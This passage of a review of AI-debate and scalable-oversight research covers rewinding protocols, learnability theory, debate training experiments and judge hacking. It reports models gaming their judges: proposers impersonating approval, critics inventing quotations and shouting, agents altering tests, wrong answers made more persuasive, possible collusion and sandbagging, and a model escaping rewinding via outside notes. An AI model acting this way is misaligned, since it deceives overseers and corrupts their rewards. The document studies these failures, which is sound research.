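The protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but it protects each individual question. Honesty is also the best strategy whatever the other debater does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement purely as a black box. Further progress would require some assumption about how people's answers relate to one another. This is discouraging for contracts, proofs and secure networks, which depend on every part being right.

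### Rewinding the prover

An overseer who runs an AI model on its own computers can save the model's state and restore it later. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make the single-prover protocol more efficient. The verifier saves the prover's state once the prover has worked out its list of answers, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about another. The restored state has no record of the earlier question, so the prover cannot tailor its next answer to it and does not need a cryptographic commitment. Cross-examination uses copies of the model for the same purpose.

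For robust computations, the resulting guarantee holds against provers with unlimited computing power, and the honest prover's work grows only in proportion to the size of the computation. But the guarantee covers only provers that the verifier can fully rewind, so it would not hold for a model that could leave notes for itself on an outside server.

Guan and colleagues also built the protocol and tested it on MNIST digits. They used a small classifier, like the six-pixel judge from 2018, as the oracle. The computation queried the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and computed whether most of the answers favoured a given digit. As the number of sets rose from 256 to 67 million, the verifier's median number of queries to the classifier stayed between 74 and 80, and its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

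At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as running the whole computation, but the prover took about 60 times as long. The verifier saved time only above roughly seven million sets, although that threshold would be much lower if each answer came from a slow model or a person instead of a table prepared in advance.

The experiment confirms that the protocol runs and that the number of questions stays flat, but it does not show that the prover was useful. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for a simple majority, the verifier could have sampled about as many sets without a prover. They also chose images with a clear majority. The prover was an ordinary program, so the experiment did not test how a language model would behave when rewound.

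### Putting learning first

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, from November 2026, argues that this whole line of theory neglects training, because a proof that a winning honest strategy exists does not show that a model will find it. The paper also questions whether computing power is the right way to think about AI's advantage over people. A model is unlikely to solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, but it may have learned facts about the world that people have not. The paper therefore centres its theory on learning.

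In its model, questions arrive one at a time. The proposer answers, the two debaters argue, and the verifier gives a verdict. The debaters never see the right answer and do not know exactly how the verifier decides. The measure of success is how many wrong answers the proposer gives.

One example shows that the choice of reward matters. The same yes-or-no question is asked repeatedly, and the proposer can support its answer with a strong or a weak argument. The verifier answers correctly when given the strong argument, whatever the opponent says, but follows the opponent's reply when given the weak one. The proposer keeps any combination of answer and argument that wins and drops any that loses. If the opponent always disagrees, the proposer settles on the right answer after at most 1.5 mistakes on average. If the opponent always agrees, the proposer has a 1 in 4 chance of starting with the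 wrong answer and the weak argument, in which case it stays wrong forever.

If an opponent's goal is to minimise losses in the worst case, even a seemingly foolish strategy like always agreeing is as good as any other, because a proposer who always has the strong argument wins every round regardless. The paper recommends instead minimising regret, which counts only the losses that a better reply could have prevented.

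In another example, debaters who each minimise their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This is a weak case for cooperation in practice. Some questions in the example force the proposer to guess which argument will work, so its worst case is already bad and it has no reason to learn the one question it could master. Ordinary training rewards every win, which would give the proposer more reason to learn that question. The cooperating debaters also share the goal of answering correctly, which oversight cannot take for granted.

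The results on unreliable verdicts are more worrying. In ordinary learning of this kind, k false labels add roughly k mistakes. In debate, if the debaters would make d mistakes while learning from a perfect verifier, k false verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to k times d. If d is 20, five false verdicts could cause about 100 mistakes.

### Little effect on experiments so far

The rewinding paper is the clearest example of a theorem influencing an experiment, since its test follows its own theorem. Guan and colleagues write that no earlier protocol designed to work with an oracle had been implemented, though Guan and Hou's attempt to train small models with prover-estimator debate is arguably an exception. Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

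The main experiments with judges still follow the looser 2018 format. The doubly-efficient protocol was public before Khan, Kenton, Elasky and their colleagues published their experiments, but none of these experiments made a debater write out a full trace or limited the judge to one disputed line. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the newer theorems would save human effort.

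Researchers could directly test the central promise of doubly-efficient debate without any training. They could plant an error in one step of a long, planned task and ask a critic to identify the faulty step. One group of judges would see only that step and the steps it depends on, and another would see everything. If the first group did as well in a fraction of the time, that would be evidence for the promise.

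## Training models by debate, 2023 to 2026

The 2018 proposal predicted that training models to win debates would make their answers truer. A test with planted errors would show how well a judge handles one disputed step, but it would not test this prediction. Researchers have published very few training runs that do. In the most substantial, from Google DeepMind in August 2026, the results supported the prediction for competition mathematics, but only after the team limited how much the critic could write.

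### Debaters with assigned answers

In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan of the AI company Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate questions about passages from QuALITY. The judge could not see the passages. Each debater wrote one speech for an assigned answer, without seeing the other's. The more strongly the judge preferred one answer, the larger the reward for the speech defending it and the larger the penalty for the opposing speech. The judge was trained alongside the debaters, using the correct answers.

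Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but saw no arguments, stayed at about 67%. The first judge's figures are averages across debaters of different strengths, and stronger debaters did not clearly make its verdicts more accurate. The gain therefore came mainly from training the judge, which requires questions with known answers.

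Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters to debate while keeping the judge fixed. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts so that its confidence would match its accuracy. At each turn the debater wrote two speeches for the same side, and training made it favour the one that left the judge more confident in the debater's answer.

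The trained debater beat its earlier self in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher when two copies of it argued. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more persuasive, but did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves.

Rebuttals contributed little to the improvement. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. As in the earlier experiments with hidden text, most of the benefit probably came from the evidence the two sides revealed.

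In both experiments the researchers assigned the answers, so training could not make them more accurate. In later experiments, a proposer writes its own solution, a critic attacks it, and the researchers measure how often the solution is correct.

### Selection as a substitute for training

In 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment approximated debate training by selecting among many samples. For each question, a proposer wrote 50 solutions and a critic wrote 50 critiques of each. A weaker judge read a solution and a critique, then estimated the probability that the solution was right. To imitate a trained proposer, the team drew several solutions at random and kept the one to which the judge gave the highest probability. To imitate a trained critic, it drew several critiques and kept the one that lowered the judge's estimate most.

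More draws make the selection stronger. If a pool holds N solutions, ranked from worst to best, the chance that the best of n draws is the one with rank k is (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ. For the top solution of 50, this is 2% with one draw, 18% with ten and 33% with twenty.

The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with hidden reasoning switched off, and the main judge was a Qwen model. They worked on 28 programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in Lean. On the programming problems, selecting solutions solely by the judge's approval raised their ratings but lowered their accuracy. Winning approval by exploiting the judge's errors in this way is judge hacking. On the puzzles, the same selection method raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

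Adding a critic countered the judge hacking on the programming problems and the proofs. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable further difference. A rebuttal by the proposer improved accuracy on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs. Giving the proposer as many extra words of reasoning as the debate used did worse than debate on programming and puzzles but better on proofs.

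One programming problem was to compute the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single worked example. One critique covered several small cases but found no clear error, and the judge put the chance that the program was right at 59%. Another critique used a network with two arms of one point each. It stated that the right answer was 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

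The right answer for that network is 5. The walk reaches one outer point on its first step. Each attempt to reach the other then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. The critic had used a faulty calculation to expose a real mistake, and the judge accepted it.

The team considers the result on optimising the critic inconclusive, because stronger selection from a fixed pool also makes the estimates noisier. A follow-up analysis suggests that extra critiques help mostly when the judge's ratings are averaged over them. Picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Selection also works on one question at a time, and only on text the model already writes, whereas a model in training can discover a trick on one question and use it on all the others.

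The critic has a larger role in *RLAC* (2025), another training method. A generator writes factual text or code, a critic picks the requirement that the output is most likely to fail, and an external check decides whether it does. Training the critic was important to the results. The external check may explain the difference, since the critic earns no reward for claiming a failure that the check doesn't confirm.

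### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the first large test of debate as a training method in which the model chose its own answers. The model in training was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and learned to play both proposer and critic. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

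The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They had known answers, but the team used these only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run with RLVR. There were four set-ups:

- RLAIF: the proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
- Debate: a critic responds to the solution before the judge decides.
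- Debate with a rebuttal: the proposer also replies to the critic.
- RLVR: a program compares the proposer's final answer with the known one.

The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share, so six votes for the answer gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both players could reason in private before writing the text that the judge and the opponent saw.

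Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FP the wrong answers it accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, and FN the right answers it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones has an accuracy of 85% and an MCC of 0.63. If the proposer learns to hide its mistakes, so that the judge accepts all the right answers and 27 of the 30 wrong ones, accuracy falls only to 73%, but MCC drops to 0.27.

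Under RLAIF, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. The judge's MCC fell steadily. With debate, the judge's MCC held up for much longer. The proposer's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed close to its peak.

| Training method | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 72.6% | 3 |
| Debate | 74.7% | 4 |
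| RLVR | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the known answers: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6).

This percentage is sensitive to RLVR's peak, which comes from a single run. It would have been 57% if that peak had been one point lower and 37% if it had been one point higher. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak really is higher than RLAIF's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

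The team could find each run's peak accuracy because it had the answers. On a task without known answers, a developer using RLAIF would see the reward climb and have no obvious reason to stop training, even as accuracy fell. For such tasks, a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much more useful than one that reaches a similar peak only briefly.

The stability of two-player training is harder to interpret because the proposer was trained more slowly than in the single-player run. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer therefore had less chance per step to learn how to fool the judge. A single-player run at the same slow pace would have been a useful control. But when the team played proposers from one stage of training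 against critics from another, the proposers' win rate had stopped rising by the later stages, so they do not seem to have been heading slowly for the same collapse.

Two simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy later fell more steeply than under ordinary RLAIF. Steps that look easy to check are apparently not enough if no model is rewarded for finding the faulty one.

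### What the players learned

Without a critic, the proposer began writing comments in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent, as if someone had already approved the solution. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The proposer also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

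With a critic, the proposer did not develop the impersonation, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify. It also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

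The reward overrode the players' instructions. A critic prompted to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions became as combative as one prompted to attack. In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers. One early response included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but training soon taught the proposer to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, since that was an easier way to win. The team calls this a mild test because a prompt is much easier to override than a learned tendency.

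The critic also exploited the judge. In a post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that some catastrophic flaw required the judge to reject the solution. In early runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The main runs therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones. The team suspects that debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

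Some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, so the limits can keep a debater from explaining them fully. The limits also make debate less general, because a developer would have to find a suitable one for each kind of task. Without known answers, it would be hard to tell whether a limit was working.

A concurrent experiment, which Kenton and colleagues compare with their own, trained the open model Qwen3-30B on competition mathematics, with the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B as one of its judges. The result was less reassuring. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious attacks on correct solutions, and the judge increasingly accepted them. Kenton and colleagues note that the starting model could already solve most of the problems, and think this is why the experimenters capped its reasoning at 768 tokens (word fragments).

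A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, as long as right answers keep scoring higher than wrong ones. This is because reinforcement learning depends on how attempts score relative to each other. Suppose that without a critic, the judge gives right answers an average score of 0.90 and persuasive wrong ones 0.85. A harsh critic might lower these scores to 0.40 and 0.10. The judge would then reject most right answers, but their advantage would grow from 0.05 to 0.30. If the critic becomes so persuasive that every answer scores close to zero, this advantage disappears, which would explain why accuracy collapsed in the runs without a length limit.

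Google DeepMind's early runs also included critics that did not train. These did no better than RLAIF, and the team concluded that the critic has to train along with the proposer. Arcadia's results, however, suggest that an untrained critic is enough. The two findings may be compatible, because a proposer that trains for long enough can learn which arguments a fixed critic fails to answer, but it cannot learn this when the critic is only used to select among 50 existing solutions, as in Arcadia's experiment. Both findings are preliminary. A direct comparison in full training runs would matter in practice, because training the critic as well makes the process slower and harder to stabilise.

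### When a rebuttal helped

Rebuttals made no difference in most inference-only experiments, but the Google DeepMind experiment offers some evidence that they can help in training.

With the usual judge, adding a rebuttal did not improve on a single critique. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. The weakened judge's MCC was most stable in debates with a rebuttal, less stable with a critique alone, and least stable with neither. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. With a rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched its accuracy under the usual judge with only a critique.

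This fits the 2018 prediction that more rounds help. It also suggests that earlier experiments missed the effect because a judge that can already work out the answer gains little from another speech.

The speeches were unlike those envisioned in the theory, though. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question. In its rebuttals, the proposer used capital letters and made accusations of its own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics in its short verdicts when it had read a rebuttal. This may be because the proposer could expose an invented quotation that the weakened judge would otherwise have believed.

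### How far these games are from the 2018 argument

The debates in these training runs have two to four turns. In the 2018 hierarchy, RLAIF corresponds to NP, and a critique and a rebuttal each add one level, so these debates are still far from PSPACE. The debate about the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ needed a hundred splits. A critic with one turn could dispute only one half of the range, and the judge would then have to count the primes in that half without help.

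The rules do not require the players to divide a claim or settle on a single disputed step, and the judge reads the whole exchange. The experiments therefore test only the first steps up the hierarchy. They do not show whether a judge can supervise an argument far too long to read, or how debate training handles obfuscated arguments, which need much longer chains of claims.

The critic's incentives also differ from those in the 2018 game, where both debaters could defend the same true answer. Here the critic earns 1 − r whether or not the solution is right. When the solution is correct, the critic can gain only by persuading the judge of something false. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept this and compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case regardless of guilt. After training, they keep only the proposer's first answer, so a critic that lies does no direct harm to users.

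This is consistent with the theory as long as the judge rejects false critiques. In the theorem, the judge accepts a correct solution whatever the critic says. In practice the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before replying, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some benefit in this, because it forces the proposer to be very convincing. But a proposer trained against false critiques may learn to write solutions that resist them instead of solutions without mistakes.

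The judge's task is also harder than it is meant to be in theory. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound, because they could check only the final answer. As a result, a real flaw in the reasoning does not settle the debate.

Suppose the question is how many even numbers from 1 to 20 are divisible by 3. The proposer says that there are six multiples of 3 and that half the multiples of 3 in any range must be even, so the answer is three. The critic correctly objects that this rule is false, since only two of the five multiples of 3 up to 15 are even. But the answer happens to be right, because the even multiples up to 20 are 6, 12 and 18. The judge has to count them itself to reach the correct verdict.

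The counting is trivial here, but for a hard problem it would amount to solving the problem, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. Kenton and colleagues list this among the study's limitations. It could also help explain why the critic's better objections did not bring the proposer's accuracy closer to that of RLVR. A fairer test of the theory would use problems where the proposer must give a complete proof and loses if any step fails, but it would need a reliable way to grade proofs.

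### Why training may miss an honest equilibrium

The equilibrium in the 2018 argument must hold against every possible strategy, but training compares only the few attempts the model writes and makes the more successful ones slightly more likely. An argument that never appears among those attempts cannot earn a reward, even if it would have worked well.

This favours tricks over substance. Suppose a critic finds a decisive counterexample in one attempt out of 10,000 but uses emphatic language in one out of 20. In eight attempts at a problem, it has a 0.08% chance of finding the counterexample at least once and a 34% chance of using emphatic language at least once. Emphatic language also works in much the same way on every problem, so the rewards for it accumulate, while each counterexample fits only one problem.

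Kenton and colleagues found signs of the same imbalance in the proposer. With only a fifth of the training problems, RLVR's gains carried over much less well to new problems, while the reward from the judge carried over better. They infer that persuading or fooling the judge is easier to generalise than mathematics because the judge's weaknesses are similar across questions. A few problems on which hacking the judge raises the reward may therefore affect a model's behaviour on many others.

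Two players that learn at the same time may also never settle into stable strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always counters the opponent's last choice will keep cycling through the three moves, and Irving and colleagues feared that debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. Kenton and colleagues matched each player against opponents from 5% of training earlier or later and saw no clear cycles, but this test could have missed slower ones. Play can also settle without becoming honest, as the critic was still quibbling when its win rate stopped changing.

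The failure may also lie with the judge. If the judge finds a certain false critique more convincing than any true reply, honesty is not an equilibrium with that judge, and better training would only help debaters find the false critique sooner. Self-play in Go avoids this problem because the rules decide who wins, so a player cannot win by fooling a judge.

One experiment helps separate these explanations. Kenton and colleagues kept the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. When rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, the critic learned to do so reasonably well. When rewarded for the judge reaching the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The critic could tell whether solutions were right and had an incentive to be truthful, but it struggled to convey the truth to the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes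 may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have stuck too closely to its first impression.

Rewarding the critic for honesty would therefore not be enough. The judge would also have to respond more reliably to good arguments, perhaps through training like that Anthropic tried in 2023. That experiment improved the judge, but it used questions with known answers about a hidden text. Nobody has yet shown that such a judge would withstand a critic that keeps training against it.

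Debate training also depends on the model it starts with. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found in 2026 that weaker judges and longer debates can make training slower to correct models that start out deliberately underperforming. Two copies of one model might also cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate gives accurate verdicts only if both players try as hard as they can to win. They therefore want to start with models that do not collude and train them so that colluding gives them no advantage.

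A safety argument based on debate therefore needs both an accurate reward and evidence that training converges on the intended strategy, as Elasky and colleagues note. When Guan and Hou tried to train small models with prover-estimator debate, neither player clearly improved, which suggests that a sound equilibrium may have no effect on training.

### Replication and tasks without known answers

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the Google DeepMind result. An exact replication would be difficult because the problems, the training algorithm and the starting version of the larger model are not public, although the judge is. The closest comparison is the Qwen experiment, which also showed that debate can raise the proposer's accuracy, but in which judge hacking got worse. The two experiments differ in their models, the difficulty of their problems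 and the length of the critiques, and it is unclear which difference matters most. Repeating the Qwen runs on harder problems and with a strict word limit would be a way to find out with relatively few resources.

There also appear to be no published debate training runs on tasks without known answers, the tasks that need debate most. Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that learns to pass tests by altering them. A program that only counts passed tests would reward this, and the agent might start ignoring what users want on other tasks too. An AI judge could object to the altered tests, particularly if a critic pointed them out, but it would also have to rule on many questions where opinions differ. Kenton and colleagues expect sound arguments to be harder to tell from flattering or merely plausible ones on such questions than in mathematics.

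For such tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models with a small judge and using a more powerful judge, kept out of the training, as a substitute for ground truth. This would be a reasonable first test, but the powerful judge might share the small one's weaknesses. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model with eight billion parameters, trained on a judge's scores without any debate, learned to exploit far stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. Experts would therefore still need to check a sample of the answers without having read the debates.

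## Judges who err in predictable ways, 2025 to 2026

The verifier in an interactive proof carries out its checks without error, but a person or language model in the same role sometimes gets one wrong. The harm depends on whether the mistakes are random or systematic. Random mistakes would probably disappear if the judge repeated the check, but systematic ones recur whenever the same kind of argument comes up, so a model trained against the judge can learn to produce that kind of argument.

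Suppose two judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. The first is careless, so any wrong answer has a 10% chance of getting through. The second always accepts a wrong answer that contains a neat table, and 10% of wrong answers do.

| Wrong answers accepted | Careless judge | Judge fooled by tables |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of five verdicts | 0.9% | 10% |
| Majority of five, after the model has learned what passes | 0.9% | 100% |

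A model cannot learn to exploit the careless judge, because no wrong answer is more likely to pass than any other. The second judge likes tables, so the model only has to add one to get a wrong answer accepted. A test of accuracy before training would not distinguish the two judges. The theorems that handle noisy oracles by asking many raters apply to raters who err like the first judge, but not to a group who all like tables.

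UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* attributes systematic human error to prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

### How far style moves a human judge

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a debater can gain from a judge's cognitive biases. Language models debated which of two suspects was guilty in a short detective story with a known solution. The researchers then had one side's later speeches rewritten to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or play on first impressions. That side accused the culprit in some debates and the innocent suspect in others.

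Each of 369 people judged one debate. Rewriting one side in a biased style shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Only 30% of judges could tell which side had used a biased style. Those who could chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

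The size of the shift is uncertain. The debates came from only four stories, and Liu and colleagues kept only the rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges and had turned none the other way. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so their effect was not purely stylistic. In training, both debaters could learn the same tricks, and the experiment did not test whether the effects would then cancel out.

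Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the same side always spoke first in each story, so some of this difference may come from the stories themselves.

### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

Theorems about debate usually assume that the full computation would give a safe result if people answered every question in it. In 2025 Irving proposed a way to drop this assumption when people make systematic errors. The proposal assumes only that people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, and nobody needs to know which ones. Bob, who disputes Alice's claim, may overrule the human answers to any set of questions no larger than this share.

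If both debaters play optimally, Alice wins exactly when her argument survives every set of answers Bob could overrule. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may overrule 100 answers. If Alice needs a majority of 1,000 judgements and 900 support her, at least 800 will still support her. If her conclusion rests on one judgement, Bob can overrule it and she loses, even if the judgement was correct. The proposal therefore protects the same kinds of argument as the robust and stable protocols, and excludes most contracts and mathematical proofs.

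The share of questions that people get wrong also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions people judge and could steer every debate into that 1%. Developers can observe which questions the debaters raise, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of those correctly.

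In the comments, a reader asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with people's. Irving suggested that developers could give some questions to larger teams of experts with more time, then compare the results with ordinary answers. Or they could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option was not ideal. It finds the largest error rate that the system can guard against while still doing useful work, which may be smaller than the rate at which people actually err.

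The reader also raised a problem with completeness. The answers that bear on one question may be a tiny share of the answers to all possible questions. If Bob chooses his set after hearing the question, he could overrule every relevant answer, and Alice would lose even when she was right.

### When a jury helps

Another possible remedy is to use several judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, show that systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win and argue that a diverse jury could reduce the risk. Adding jurors does not help if they all share a bias, because a majority vote preserves it.

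Suppose each of three jurors always errs on a fixed 10% of questions. If all three err on the same questions, the majority also errs on 10%. If their errors are independent, the majority errs on 2.8%. Diverse jurors therefore get fewer questions wrong, but a debater who finds those questions can still win on them every time. This is why Voudouris, Witte and Akata stress reliability on the worst claims a debater can reach, not only on average.

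*SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for the benefit of voting. If K judges each have error rate e, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the combined error is

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

Averaging three judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to a third of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.8, three judges reduce it only to 87%, and no number of judges can reduce it below 80%. In tests of small language models, the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes, and the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge.

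*RoPoLL* shows that one corrupted judge in a jury of models can distort an ordinary average of the jury's scores without limit. A more robust way of combining scores can tolerate corruption in up to half the jury, but it offers no protection when most jurors are wrong in the same way.

### People gained from debate and most model judges did not

In October 2026 Carro, Mester and colleagues tested single judges and juries, with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft. Unlike in many earlier experiments, the debaters had no hidden text to quote from. The judges first chose between two statements, then read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

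| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The only statistically significant changes were the gains from debate on the same question and from both kinds of voting. The results support the 2018 prediction that debate helps an unaided judge, though 57.6% is only 7.6 points better than guessing. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, so part of its gain may have come from people replacing one guess with another.

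Weighting votes by confidence makes sense here because more confident judges were right more often. After a debate, those who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. Group discussion did not improve accuracy. Judges who discussed a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards.

Debate's effect on model judges varied widely. When the models had not been given a belief about the topic, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also used prompts to give models true or false beliefs about a topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by about 10 points. But Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it started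 with a true belief and less accurate when it started with a false one, so debate seems to have reinforced its initial belief.

No jury procedure was significantly more accurate than model judges were before the debate, and juries of seven did no better than juries of three. When copies of one model discussed a case, those in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In juries of three, judges gave up a minority view 25.8% of the time when it was correct and 17.7% of the time when it was incorrect. In juries made up of different models, judges kept correct minority views more often than incorrect ones, though this reversal was clear only in juries of seven. Those juries also used different personas, so it is unclear whether the variety of models or of personas helped.

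Training relies mostly on model judges, so the gain among human judges is little evidence that debate would produce accurate rewards. The results for model judges are also inconclusive, because most of them already knew many of the facts, which left little room for improvement, and their prompts told them both to keep an assigned belief and to revise it if given good reasons. The debaters did not train against the judges, so the experiment could not show how well human or model judges would resist a debater that had learned their weaknesses.

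### How training finds a judge's errors

Two 2026 studies followed this process in ordinary training, where a judge scores answers without input from a critic. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers. Training then made the model more likely to give answers like those it had accepted. The study measured accuracy separately by checking the model's answers against the known ones, and this check was not used in training.

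Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Training had made the model's wrong answers more convincing. A fixed copy of the original judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. These answers had become shorter and better organised, but their arithmetic was still wrong. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the share accepted barely changed and accuracy rose slightly.

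The convincing errors also fooled judges that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

A jury of three model families still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, even though acceptance required a unanimous vote. Training directly against such a jury did not help. Zhou's explanation is that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, so when an answer looks more plausible, every judge is more likely to accept it, and so is any jury that counts their votes in the usual way.

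The large gaps between pass rate and accuracy depend on an artificially weak model. Zhou made it answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, to leave room for errors. The gap cannot be larger than the share of wrong answers, so a model that is 20% accurate can have a gap of up to 80 points. When the model was allowed to reason, its accuracy was about 84%, which limited the gap to about 16 points, and the measured gap was 9. The danger is therefore greatest on problems that the model usually gets wrong, where supervision also matters most.

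When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, the rate at which it accepted wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. This protection depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, because otherwise it would have no reliable answer to compare with the model's.

### The judge's ability and the gap between judge and model

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked what determines how quickly and deeply a model in training fools its judge. It may be the gap in ability between the two; Kenton and colleagues suggest that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is the weaker one. Or the judge's own ability may matter most.

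Wang trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics, using twelve pairings of model and judge. In all eleven pairings where Wang recorded acceptance, the judges came to accept a larger share of answers to new problems. Accuracy on those problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average. With a one-billion-parameter judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the judge came to accept nearly every answer. Training on known answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points but did not clearly help the smaller model, so the judge was not the only obstacle for the smaller model.

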